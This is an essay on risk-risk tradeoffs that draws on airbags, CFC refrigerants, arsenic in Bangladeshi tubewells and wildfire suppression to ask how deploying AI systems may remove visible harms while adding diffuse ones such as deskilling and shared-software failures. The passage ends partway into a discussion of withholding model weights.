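# Weighing the Visible Harms an AI Removes Against the Diffuse Harms It May Create

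## What a risk-risk tradeoff is

A risk-risk tradeoff arises when a measure that reduces one harm creates or increases another. Doctors have dealt with this problem longest, and they call an injury "iatrogenic" when the treatment caused it. The economist Lester Lave described the same problem in government regulation in 1981, and legal scholars and risk analysts have since developed a small body of theory about it. That theory now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A driverless taxi may crash less often than a human driver, and software that reads mammograms may find cancers that a radiologist misses, but both also add uncounted harms.

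Car airbags are a good first example because there are numbers for both the lives they saved and the people they killed. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures published in 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is roughly eighty lives saved for each driver killed, and about five for each child killed.

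The fast inflation that lets airbags save adults also killed children. An airbag has to fill faster than the blink of an eye to catch an adult before they hit the steering wheel or dashboard, and anyone already close to it takes the full force. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed the children's deaths up to November 1996 in a proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*. The 32 children died in low-speed crashes. Nine were infants in rear-facing seats, which sit almost against the dashboard. Another 18 wore no belt, and most of the older children appear to have slid forward as the driver braked.

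Deaths in frontal crashes were the target risk here, the harm that a decision-maker sets out to reduce. Deaths from the airbag were the countervailing risk, a harm that the same decision creates or increases. Both terms belong to "risk tradeoff analysis", the framework that Graham and Wiener developed in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) through case studies ranging from hormone therapy to lead recycling.

A countervailing risk is different from a cost, and Wiener wants analysts to keep the two separate. Money that a hospital spends on one patient is money it cannot spend on another, but a drug with side effects would harm people even if it were free. Rascoff and Revesz do not accept this distinction. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), they treat ill health that follows from lost income as a side effect of regulation. For AI, the narrower sense seems more useful, since a system that cost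 nothing to run could still erode the skills of the people who rely on it.

### Four types

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the added harm is the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The examples below come from NHTSA, Wiener, and Rascoff and Revesz.

| Type | Added harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind | Same people | Driver airbags prevent many crash deaths among drivers and cause a few |
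| Substitution | Different kind | Same people | Tris, a flame retardant in children's pajamas, protected children from fire and raised their risk of cancer |
| Transfer | Same kind | Other people | Stripping asbestos from a building spares its occupants some exposure and exposes the removal workers |
| Transformation | Different kind | Other people | Banning asbestos prevents cancers among those who would have breathed it, and could cause road deaths by taking away a good brake lining |

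Wiener offers such cases to show how common the pattern is, but he does not vouch for each one and suspects that some people have exaggerated them.

The types of tradeoff call for different kinds of judgment. An offset needs only subtraction, such as 1,500 minus 19. A substitution needs some way to compare different harms, such as a burn and a cancer. In one set of surveys that Wiener cites, respondents preferred a death from sudden injury to a death from cancer by a factor of about two. A transfer can reduce total harm and still leave some people with a grievance. Passenger airbags saved more people than they killed, but NHTSA's analysts found by late 1995 that children 12 and under, as a group, were more likely to die with the airbag than without it.

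Where a case falls in the grid also depends on how finely one divides the population. Ten of the 19 drivers killed were women no taller than five feet two inches, many of whom had moved the seat forward. The driver airbag is an offset if all drivers are treated as one group, but it starts to look like a transfer if short women are considered separately.

The labels can also mislead because different authors use them differently. Rascoff and Revesz call a switch between products a "substitution effect," as when a ban on the sweetener cyclamate sent consumers to saccharin, another suspected carcinogen. In Graham and Wiener's grid, this switch is an offset, because the same consumers face the same kind of harm.

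### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener borrowed a diagram from economics to show the choices available in a tradeoff. The vertical axis shows protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis shows protection against the countervailing risk. The risk protection frontier is the curve joining the best combinations a society can reach with its present technology and resources. The powerful airbags of the early 1990s sit high on the curve because they protect adults well but children badly. Weaker airbags sit further down because they kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Moving along the curve reduces one risk but increases the other. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat would push the whole curve outward and protect both groups better. Graham and Wiener call such an alternative risk-superior.

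NHTSA expected that weakening airbags would save some people and kill others. When it proposed letting manufacturers weaken them by 20 to 35 percent on average, it warned that the change might kill more unbelted adults than the number of people it saved. It estimated that deaths among unbelted adults would rise by between near zero and 16 percent, and it considered the change a stopgap until smart airbags arrived.

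*An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) compared crash deaths through 2004 in cars certified before and after NHTSA relaxed its test. Among children in the front seat, the risk of dying in a frontal crash was 45 percent lower with the newer airbags. The risk had not changed significantly for drivers or for passengers 13 and over, so the expected loss did not appear, though the data can't rule out a small one. The comparison is not a clean test of weaker airbags, because manufacturers also altered folds, tethers and inflators, and some changed little. Still, the most likely explanation is that the first airbags were more violent than they needed to be, so they could be made safer for children without making them less safe for adults. An apparent tradeoff may only be a fault in one design, which is a reason to look for a better design before deciding how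 many people in one group to give up for another.

The cheapest improvement, which required no engineering, was NHTSA's campaign urging parents to put children in the back seat, where the airbag could not reach them. Adults lost nothing by it. Kahane found that the campaign and the redesign together cut the rate at which airbags killed children in low- and moderate-speed crashes by 93 percent per vehicle-year. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, gives the rear seat and the smarter airbag as his example of a risk-superior option. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) required the smarter airbag in every new vehicle by September 2006.

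Pushing the frontier outward still leaves tradeoffs along the new frontier. When Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics in the 1860s, the death rate after amputation in one hospital fell from 45 to 15 percent, but the chemicals also damaged patients' tissue. Lister spent two decades looking for gentler antiseptics, and surgeons later turned to sterilizing their instruments with heat before operating.

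### Why decision-makers neglect side effects

Wiener observes that a single able person who felt every consequence of a choice would presumably strike a reasonable balance between the risks. Few real decisions are made by such a person, and Graham and Wiener trace the neglect of some risks to single missions, fragmented institutions, narrow attention and the absence of affected people from the decision.

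Public agencies have missions, and statutes sometimes hold them to those missions. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, challengers pointed out that ozone also screens out ultraviolet light, so reducing it might cause more skin cancers and cataracts. The agency replied that the law let it consider ozone only as a pollutant. A federal appeals court found it "bizarre" that a health statute would limit the agency to considering half of a substance's health effects, and sent the question back to the agency. The agency then weighed the added harm against the benefit and judged it negligible by comparison, though some economists disputed its reading of the evidence. Rascoff and Revesz, who recount the case, see it as a sign of how seriously courts had begun to take arguments like the challengers'.

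Fragmentation causes harm even when everyone means well. Wiener cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, in which treatment injured patients in 3.7 percent of stays. Reviewers attributed 58 percent of those injuries to gaps in the hospitals' administrative procedures. For example, one specialist might prescribe a drug without knowing that another has recorded the patient's allergy to it. Government is fragmented in the same way, with separate offices for air, water and car safety.

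Everyone's attention is limited and goes to what is recent and large. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, contrasts the anger over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with the indifference to burning coal, whose harm to the air is well documented. But Esty thinks the most powerful cause of neglect is that regulators find it easy to disregard a side effect spread thinly over many people, especially people outside their remit. The people harmed then have no part in the decision. In the New York hospitals, injuries from treatment were more common among the uninsured and in poor minority neighborhoods.

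The problem of the missing voice also arises with AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the groups they judged most vulnerable differed from those they held responsible, chiefly AI developers and governance bodies. Other dangerous industries address this mismatch with enforced standards and liability law, but for AI these are new or do not exist.

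In *Redistributing Risk*, an early essay on the subject, Whipple grants that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk elsewhere. Rascoff and Revesz object that analysts who look only for harmful side effects will bias every verdict against acting. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, cleaned the air and also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener replies that the 1995 book had already called for counting such benefits. Whoever is right about the book, the objection applies to AI deployments, which can also have beneficial side effects.

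### When the technology is the intervention

Graham and Wiener were mainly concerned with the side effects of regulation. With AI, the deployed technology is itself the intervention. A hospital that installs diagnostic software, like NHTSA with the airbag, is acting against one harm and may cause another. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) extends the framework in this way, treating both a new technology and its regulation as bundles of opportunities and risks.

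Banning or delaying an AI system is therefore an intervention too. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the general argument against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulating an activity even without evidence that it is likely to do significant harm. Every option, including inaction, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. If a city keeps driverless taxis off its streets, for example, the crashes they would have prevented still happen.

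For a ban on the taxis, the labels swap. The ban's target is whatever hidden harm the taxis would do, and its side effect is the crashes that continue. To avoid confusion, "target risk" will always mean the harm that people deploy the AI to reduce, and "countervailing risk" the harm that deployment adds, even when the decision is about a ban.

Some writers doubt that sorting risks into two columns can capture what happens when people adapt to a new system. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) asks what new behavior any AI regulation will cause, and argues that finer risk categories will not answer this. The same question applies to deploying an AI system. A radiologist who knows that software will check every scan may start to read scans differently, and testing the software alone would not reveal the change.

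Risk-superior options, which lower both risks in a tradeoff, can also be sought in AI safety. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines the tradeoff between the danger that a powerful system pursues the wrong goals and the danger that malicious people direct it. Technical fixes for one danger can worsen the other, but easing competition between developers plausibly lowers both.

### Visible and diffuse harm

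Airbags were an easy case in one respect, because their side effect was easier to see than their benefit. NHTSA's investigators identified the children airbags killed one crash at a time, whereas the number of lives saved was a statistical estimate. The children's deaths were a visible harm, meaning one whose cases people can count soon after they happen and trace to a cause. Even so, the agency began its campaign only in October 1995, though the first child had died in 1993.

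With AI the positions are often reversed. Crashes and missed cancers are visible, while much of the harm AI may add is diffuse, meaning it is hard to count or trace because it is spread over many people, delayed, or produced by many uses together. Refrigerants that ended poisonings in the home but thinned the ozone layer did this kind of harm. Wiener describes a double standard, taken from the policy scholar Howard Margolis, in which analysts assume the worst about the target risk on thin evidence but accept a side effect only once it is proven beyond dispute. Analysts who apply this standard tend to discount diffuse harm, because proof of it comes late, if at all. Wiener's own rule is to pick the option that removes the most harm net of what it adds, which requires an estimate of both.

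Some diffuse harms build up through repeated use. Prescribing antibiotics to one child who does not need them does little noticeable damage, but many such prescriptions together breed resistant bacteria. In a survey that Wiener cites, 35 percent of physicians admitted that they sometimes wrote such prescriptions because a parent asked. Any loss of skill among people who rely on an AI system would build up in the same way, through many uses that each look harmless.

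A system-wide failure is a rare event in which many parts fail together because they share a cause. Human drivers make different mistakes, but ten thousand taxis running the same software can all make the same one on the same morning. Gradual harm leaves a trend that someone could find by measuring the right thing early enough, but a shared fault may leave none. The fleet's crash record can look excellent until the fault appears.

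## Past technologies that replaced a visible hazard with a hidden one

The harms in the next three cases took much longer to be noticed or accepted than the airbag deaths did. Manufacturers sold CFC refrigerants for more than forty years before chemists suspected that they destroyed ozone. Village wells in Bangladesh delivered arsenic for about twenty years. American foresters put out every fire they could, which made the fires they missed worse. The cases differ considerably in what people could have known at the start, and that difference is more useful to an analyst today than the fact that all three went wrong.

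### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, all toxic gases, and their pipes sometimes leaked. Ammonia and sulfur dioxide stink, according to a reference article from EBSCO, but methyl chloride has only a faint and not unpleasant smell, so a family could breathe it all night without noticing. In 1929 three Chicago doctors, Kegel, McNally and Pope, described 29 people poisoned by leaking refrigerators, ten of whom died.

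Thomas Midgley Jr. was an engineer at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. In the fall of 1928 he set out to find a gas that would neither burn nor poison anyone. He and the chemist Albert Henne made a series of compounds and tested each for boiling point, flammability and toxicity. Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) describes how Midgley presented the gas they chose to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and DuPont sold the gas as Freon, the first of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Within five years Frigidaire and other makers had sold more than eight million new refrigerators using it.

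Popular histories tend to add to this story a 1929 disaster at a Cleveland hospital that was caused by X-ray film. It killed 123 people on May 15, by the count in *Grief Would Be Defeat*, Cleveland Clinic's own account. The *Freon* essay blames an explosion from a methyl chloride leak, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the writer Bill Bryson to much the same effect. But the National Board of Fire Underwriters, whose report appeared within three weeks, traced the poison to nitrocellulose film in a basement storeroom with a leaking steam line. Fumes from the film, about 30 percent carbon monoxide and 30 percent nitrogen peroxide, rose through the pipe ducts and filled the building.

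US Deadly Events' *1929 — May 15, Cleveland Clinic (hospital) Fire/explosion/poison gas, Cleveland, OH* reprints long extracts from the underwriters' report, and none of them mentions a refrigerant. The physical details don't fit a refrigerant either. Firefighters encountered a yellowish-brown vapor, and people smelled burning nitrocellulose several blocks away, whereas methyl chloride is colorless and nearly odorless. Accounts of the fire disagree on some points. For example, the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster* lists a bare light bulb as the suspected source of the heat that reached the film. Midgley had begun his search for a safer refrigerant the previous fall, so the fire can't have prompted it.

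Leaking refrigerators killed people a few at a time, at home, and such deaths are easy to forget. Crediting Freon with preventing another disaster like the Cleveland Clinic fire exaggerates the risk it was meant to reduce, and so the benefit the world got in exchange for damage to the ozone layer.

What Midgley showed on stage was true. A CFC leak in a kitchen harms almost nobody, because the molecule is so stable that hardly anything in the lower atmosphere reacts with it. For the same reason it doesn't break down there or wash out in the rain. Over years the air carries it up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light, in two steps:

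Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second frees the chlorine to repeat the reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

Nobody could reasonably have worked out in 1930 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Physicists knew that ozone blocked ultraviolet light, but scientists would not learn how chlorine destroys ozone for decades. People could have asked the simpler question of where all the gas went, but nobody measured it until the early 1970s, when James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, found CFCs in the air all the way down the Atlantic. In 1973 he and two colleagues wrote that the presence of CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard."

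Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the opposite conclusion in June 1974. They reasoned that a gas which nothing destroys lower down must eventually reach the stratosphere, and calculated that it would destroy ozone there. Invention & Technology attributes to them an estimate that a 5 percent loss of ozone would cause 40,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. By then the main problem was spray cans, which Midgley had not planned for. They release all their gas, while a refrigerator keeps most of it sealed in.

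The United States stopped using CFCs in spray cans in 1978, when their harm to the ozone layer had been calculated but not yet measured. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but its software flagged readings that low as probable errors, and the NASA team was still checking them when the British paper came out.

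Chemists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly across the whole planet. They had not accounted for the clouds that form in the extreme cold over Antarctica, which speed up ozone destruction, or for the polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps the cold air. The 1974 warning was therefore right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but wrong about where and how fast. Holding off until every detail was right would have meant waiting eleven more years.

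Twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since joined. Rich countries agreed to end CFC production by 1996 and have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch, a small sum for changing a worldwide industry. The greater burden is the long wait for the ozone layer to recover. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts ozone's expected return to 1980 levels at around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Ozone-destroying gases above Antarctica have come about a third of the way back down since their peak around 2000.

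The ozone layer's recovery is hard to judge from a single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979 and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex.

The Montreal Protocol also exempted CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more does. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* gives their projection as 3.6 percent through 2100, a leak rate that could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years.

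Industry replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cutting HFCs, and had 164 parties according to a September 2025 WMO announcement. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes countries phasing out the last HCFCs while they cut HFCs.

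Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, a flammable gas. Engineers made this acceptable by using very little of it, usually less than 150 grams, in a well-sealed system, which was part of the eventual answer to Midgley's problem. It isn't clear that factories in 1930 could have sealed refrigerators that well, but manufacturers had little reason to try once Freon was on sale.

### Tubewells and arsenic

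In the 1970s diarrhea killed up to 36 of every 1,000 infants in Bangladesh. Many villagers drank from ponds and rivers that carried human waste. Over the following decades aid agencies, the government and later families sank millions of tubewells, narrow pipes with hand pumps that bring up groundwater with far fewer germs. Tubewells eventually supplied 95 percent of rural people, and infant deaths from diarrhea fell to 13 per 1,000.

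Wu, van Geen and colleagues (2011), in *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*, think that several changes, not just the wells, produced the fall in diarrhea deaths. Over the same years, health workers handed out oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that keeps a sick child from dying of dehydration, and sanitation, hygiene and nutrition improved. The death rates they cite support this. Infant deaths from all causes fell from 140 to 65 per 1,000, and those from causes other than diarrhea halved, from 104 to 52. Wells can't explain much of the drop in these other deaths, and whatever does explain it probably reduced diarrhea deaths too.

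The wells probably did reduce childhood diarrhea. Wu, Yunus and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of tubewell access and tubewell depth on childhood diarrhea in Matlab*, studied 142 villages in a rural district where health workers recorded nearly 60,000 cases. Each step up a three-level scale of well density was associated with 13 percent lower odds of an above-average diarrhea rate, but only outside a flood embankment. Nobody seems to have established how many deaths the wells prevented, so the size of their benefit remains unclear.

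The groundwater also carried arsenic, which occurs naturally in the sediment. People can't see, smell or taste it, and the skin lesions it causes take years to appear and the cancers take decades. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, began diagnosing arsenic poisoning in villagers on the Indian side of the border, and officials first found arsenic in a Bangladeshi well in 1993. A national survey in the late 1990s found that a third of tubewells exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms per liter. Between 35 and 77 million people were at risk.

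Unlike the chemistry of the ozone layer, the arsenic hazard was knowable from the start. Arsenic was a well-known poison, and a competent laboratory of the 1970s could have measured it in a glass of water. But the program aimed to eliminate germs, so its staff tested for those. As late as 1992, the British Geological Survey analyzed Bangladeshi groundwater for a long list of elements but not arsenic. Villagers later sued, and Britain's highest court dismissed the claim in 2006.

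The cheapest way to reduce arsenic exposure was to test every well and tell people the result. After field workers did this between 2000 and 2005, an estimated 30 to 50 percent of households with a high-arsenic shallow well switched to a neighbor's lower-arsenic one. This seems to have brought back some of the original hazard, diarrheal disease. In their study of arsenic mitigation, Wu and colleagues compared children in Matlab who drank from different shallow wells. Diarrhea was 11 percent more likely where the water held 10 to 50 micrograms of arsenic per liter than where it held more than 50, and 26 percent more likely where it held 10 or less. This is probably because a layer of fine sediment often lies over high-arsenic groundwater and keeps sewage out, while low-arsenic groundwater tends to lack that layer.

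The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The researchers often had to assume that a household drank from the nearest well. They also had few shallow wells that were low in arsenic, the kind that mattered most. Of the shallow wells that served children, only 239 were low in arsenic, while 3,920 were high.

Deep wells may lower the risks of both arsenic poisoning and infection, because they reach older sediment with little arsenic and few germs. They also cost five to ten times as much as shallow wells, so there are fewer of them, and people who walk farther for water and store it longer can contaminate it before drinking it. In *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh*, Goel, Ziade and colleagues (2026) tested whether this contamination cancels the benefit of cleaner well water. They analyzed more than 84,000 visits to Matlab homes with young children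 in 2018 and 2019. Homes that used a deep well had 0.83 times the rate of childhood diarrhea of homes that used a shallow one (95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 0.96).

That is good news for Matlab, where the walk to a deep well averages about 63 meters, but it may not hold everywhere. Goel and colleagues note that Buchmann and colleagues (2019), working in the Barishal region, found higher infant mortality among households more than 400 meters from a deep well. In 2015, more than twenty years after the discovery, 27 percent of Matlab households still drank from wells that had failed the arsenic test or had never been tested.

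### Putting out every fire

In August 1910 fires burned about three million acres of Idaho and Montana in a few days and killed more than 80 people, most of them firefighters. The US Forest Service concluded that it should fight every fire. From 1935 it told crews to control each one by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. Today crews stop all but a few percent of fires while they are small.

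In the dry pine forests of the West, this success also created a hazard. Lightning and Indigenous people had set low fires there every decade or so that burned off needles, brush and saplings but left the big trees standing. Without those fires, fuel piled up, and young trees grew in that could carry flames to the treetops.

There were plenty of warnings. California landowners argued for "light burning" in the 1910s, and the Forest Service campaigned against them. Harold Weaver, a government forester, published the case for fire in ponderosa pine in 1943. A committee under the zoologist Starker Leopold told the Interior Department in 1963 that thickets were filling the Sierra Nevada. The Forest Service dropped its ten o'clock rule in the 1970s but mostly kept suppressing fires. This is the hardest of the three cases to excuse, because the agency had heard the argument almost from the start.

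*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a "suppression bias" that would exist even if fuel never built up. Crews can put out mild fires but often can't put out extreme ones, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 fires start in a year, 90 mild and 10 extreme, and crews stop 95 percent of the mild ones but only 20 percent of the extreme ones. Four or five mild fires and eight extreme ones get away, so extreme fires make up a tenth of the fires that start but nearly two-thirds of those that spread. If hotter weather then turns ten of the mild fires extreme, the number that get away rises from about 12 to 20. Without crews, all 100 would spread in either case.

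In simulations by Kreider and colleagues, suppression made the area burned grow three to five times faster over time than it would have without suppression. It also raised average severity by about as much as a century of fuel accumulation or of climate change. Less land still burned in a given year than if nobody had fought fires. These model results depend on how sharply crews' success falls off as fires get hotter.

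Later work supports the older point that forests now burn less than they used to. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases in area burned* (Parks et al., 2025) compares fires since 1984 with the scars that earlier fires left in old trees at about 1,850 sites. The sites had seen only 23 percent of the fire that the historical record would predict. The finding doesn't extend to every forest. High-elevation lodgepole pine forests, for example, have always burned rarely and intensely, so a few decades of firefighting changed them much less.

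Putting fire back into forests works, but it is slow, smoky and sometimes dangerous. Davis and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of conifer forests in the western United States and found that planned burning, alone or after thinning, made later wildfires 62 to 72 percent less severe. In 2022 the Forest Service lit two fires in New Mexico to reduce fuel. Both escaped, and they merged into the largest wildfire in the state's history. The agency's plan from that year calls for treating up to 50 million acres in a decade.

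Leaded gasoline often appears alongside CFCs because Midgley invented both, but it was a different kind of mistake, since the problem it solved had never poisoned anyone. Tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, the small mistimed explosions that waste an engine's power, and carmakers accepted a known poison in return for better performance. Workers who made the additive went insane, yet the US surgeon general took no action after a public conference in 1925. According to the historian Gerald Markowitz, quoted by CNN, the industry pointed to the lack of proof that exhaust would injure anyone. *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* reports that drivers had already bought 1.1 billion liters of leaded fuel by the summer of 1925. The United States began phasing it out only in the mid-1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. A more careful search for side effects would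 not have helped much, because the evidence already existed and the difficulty was getting anyone to act on it. In other cases, such as the PFAS chemicals, the difficulty was getting companies to disclose the evidence.

### Alarms that turned out false

People tell these stories because they ended badly. Safety measures that work without causing hidden harm are soon forgotten. For example, the Cleveland fire led hospitals to switch to X-ray film on a cellulose acetate base, which burns slowly, and no sizable hidden harm has come to light since. An analyst who learns only from CFCs and arsenic will overestimate how often safety improvements cause hidden harm.

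The European Environment Agency faced this objection over *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of cases, including CFCs, in which governments ignored signs of danger. For the second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which a government regulates as a precaution against a danger that turns out not to exist. They gathered 88 cases that someone had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. In the rest, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, nobody had regulated anything, or the dispute was about a tradeoff between risks.

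Hansen and Tickner describe four false alarms, and the response to one of them did serious harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralyzing nerve disorder that killed some of them. The other three alarms concerned food irradiation, the possible return of a corn blight, and the sweetener saccharin, which gave rats bladder cancer through a process that doesn't occur in people. Hansen and Tickner think fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not hold back precaution where there is good reason for it.

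The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, a critic of precaution, had read the record differently. His *But Is It True?* (1995) reviewed many of the best-known scares and judged the evidence behind most of them weak. The two verdicts are closer than they look, because much depends on how unsettled cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only once the evidence clears the suspected hazard, but few products are ever cleared, and a ban removes much of the reason to keep studying one. This is close to the double standard that Wiener criticizes, with the sides reversed, since it gives the alarm the benefit of the doubt.

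Four in 88 can't be taken as a general rate either, because the 88 cases come from people who wanted to show that governments overreact, just as the agency's first volume came from people who wanted to show that they don't react enough. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem when they compared regulation in Europe and the United States by listing almost 3,000 risks and drawing 100 at random. They found no significant difference in caution from 1970 to 2004, although earlier studies based on a handful of prominent cases had suggested one. Nobody seems to have done the same for safety measures and their side effects, so how often a swap like Freon goes wrong remains unknown.

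### Warning signs

The cases can show where a harm might go unnoticed, but not how often that happens. The most useful warning sign seems to be that the tests measured the old hazard. Midgley tested for fire and poison, the well program tested for germs, and the Forest Service counted burned acres. The results were accurate and encouraging, but none of them could have revealed the new harm. Before a technology goes into use, an analyst can check whether each measurement would change if the suspected side effect were real.

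A hazard discovered late does more damage when its effects persist. Freon stays in the air for about a century. A villager who changes wells clears most of the arsenic from their body within days, but cancers from the earlier exposure can appear decades later. Dead wood stays on the ground until it rots, burns or is removed. This persistence is also a reason to keep a choice open while the evidence is poor.

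In all three cases, nearly everyone adopted the same solution, which multiplies the damage and removes the comparison that would reveal it. Everyone on Earth lives under the same ozone layer, so researchers could only compare the present with the past, and they could do that at Halley Bay because someone had been taking readings there since 1957. In Bangladesh, the arsenic varied from well to well, so researchers could compare neighboring wells once anybody tested them. For fire, ecologists have compared California with the Sierra San Pedro Mártir, a mountain range in northern Mexico where firefighting began only in the 1970s. Its open pine forest gives some idea of what California's might look like today.

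The people who noticed the harm mostly had no stake in the measure being used. They included two university chemists, a dermatologist in another country, and a forester at a different agency. Those in charge saw that measure improving and had little reason to look at others.

None of these signs proves that a harm exists. Chlorinated drinking water and iodized salt are nearly universal in many countries, yet they have done enormous good with little downside. Saccharin, a false alarm, was easier to check than the real hazards. It leaves the body quickly and many people never used it, so researchers could compare users with non-users and settle the question.

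AI systems show only some of the signs. Operators can withdraw software overnight, unlike CFCs already in the atmosphere, but a hospital that has stopped training people to read scans unaided will need years to recover that skill. Accuracy tests resemble Midgley's because they count the errors that the system is supposed to remove. If every hospital in a region installs the same software in the same year, there will be no unexposed group for comparison.

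## Setting the options and the baseline

Before counting any harm, an analyst needs to write down the options, the time period, the people whose harms count, and the baseline. The baseline is what would happen without the AI, including what others would do. These choices can settle the answer in advance. Someone in 1930 who compared Freon with ammonia over ten years, and counted only harms to families who owned refrigerators, would have approved Freon even knowing that it would damage the ozone layer.

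### Options, period and people

A list that holds only "deploy" and "refuse" may leave out the best choice. A hospital considering software that reads mammograms has at least five options:

- deploy fully, so that the software replaces one of the two radiologists who read each scan
- deploy in part, at one clinic or only for the easiest scans
- redesign, for example by having the radiologist record a verdict before seeing the software's
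- wait until a set date or until a particular study reports
- refuse

Redesign deserves the most thought because it is the most likely source of a risk-superior option. Comparing strong airbags with weak ones would not have revealed the option of using the back seat. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, makes a similar point about AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the size of its risks depends on how people build it as well as on whether they do.

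Waiting without an end date or a condition for ending it is a slow refusal. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a large-scale example from November, when Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

The period matters most for gradual harm. If radiologists lose skill over ten years, a two-year pilot will not show it. As for people, economists say that someone has "standing" if the analysis counts their gains and losses. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University lists deciding who has standing as the first step of a cost-benefit analysis. In the mammogram decision, today's patients have standing, but it is easier to forget the trainees who would get less practice and the patients they will treat in 2040.

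### Where the baseline goes wrong

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, argue for comparing a new machine with the process it would replace, though people often compare it with a flawless one. They explain that this is hard because often nobody knows how frequently the old process fails. The outcomes come late, checking is expensive, or the process has run for so long that everyone presumes it is safe. European transport regulation has a principle for such cases called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

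Another mistake is to assume that the alternative will stay the same. Automatic braking in ordinary cars keeps improving, so a driverless fleet meant to run until 2036 has to be safer than human drivers in 2036 as well as today's. The alternative can also get worse, as it would in a region where radiologists are retiring faster than hospitals can replace them. The AI changes too, so a hospital that waits a year will be deciding about next year's software.

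The hardest part of the baseline to predict is what other people will do. If a hospital refuses an AI note-taker, its doctors may paste patient notes into a public chatbot, which is probably worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole company, arguing that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. This belief is convenient for someone who sells AI, but that doesn't make it false. We can check it, at least in part, by asking who would really go without AI if the company didn't build it.

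### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models that question. A laboratory has finished an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders, such as one that finds security holes in software. It can keep the system on its own servers and control who uses it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the system. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can run the system, and nobody can recall it.

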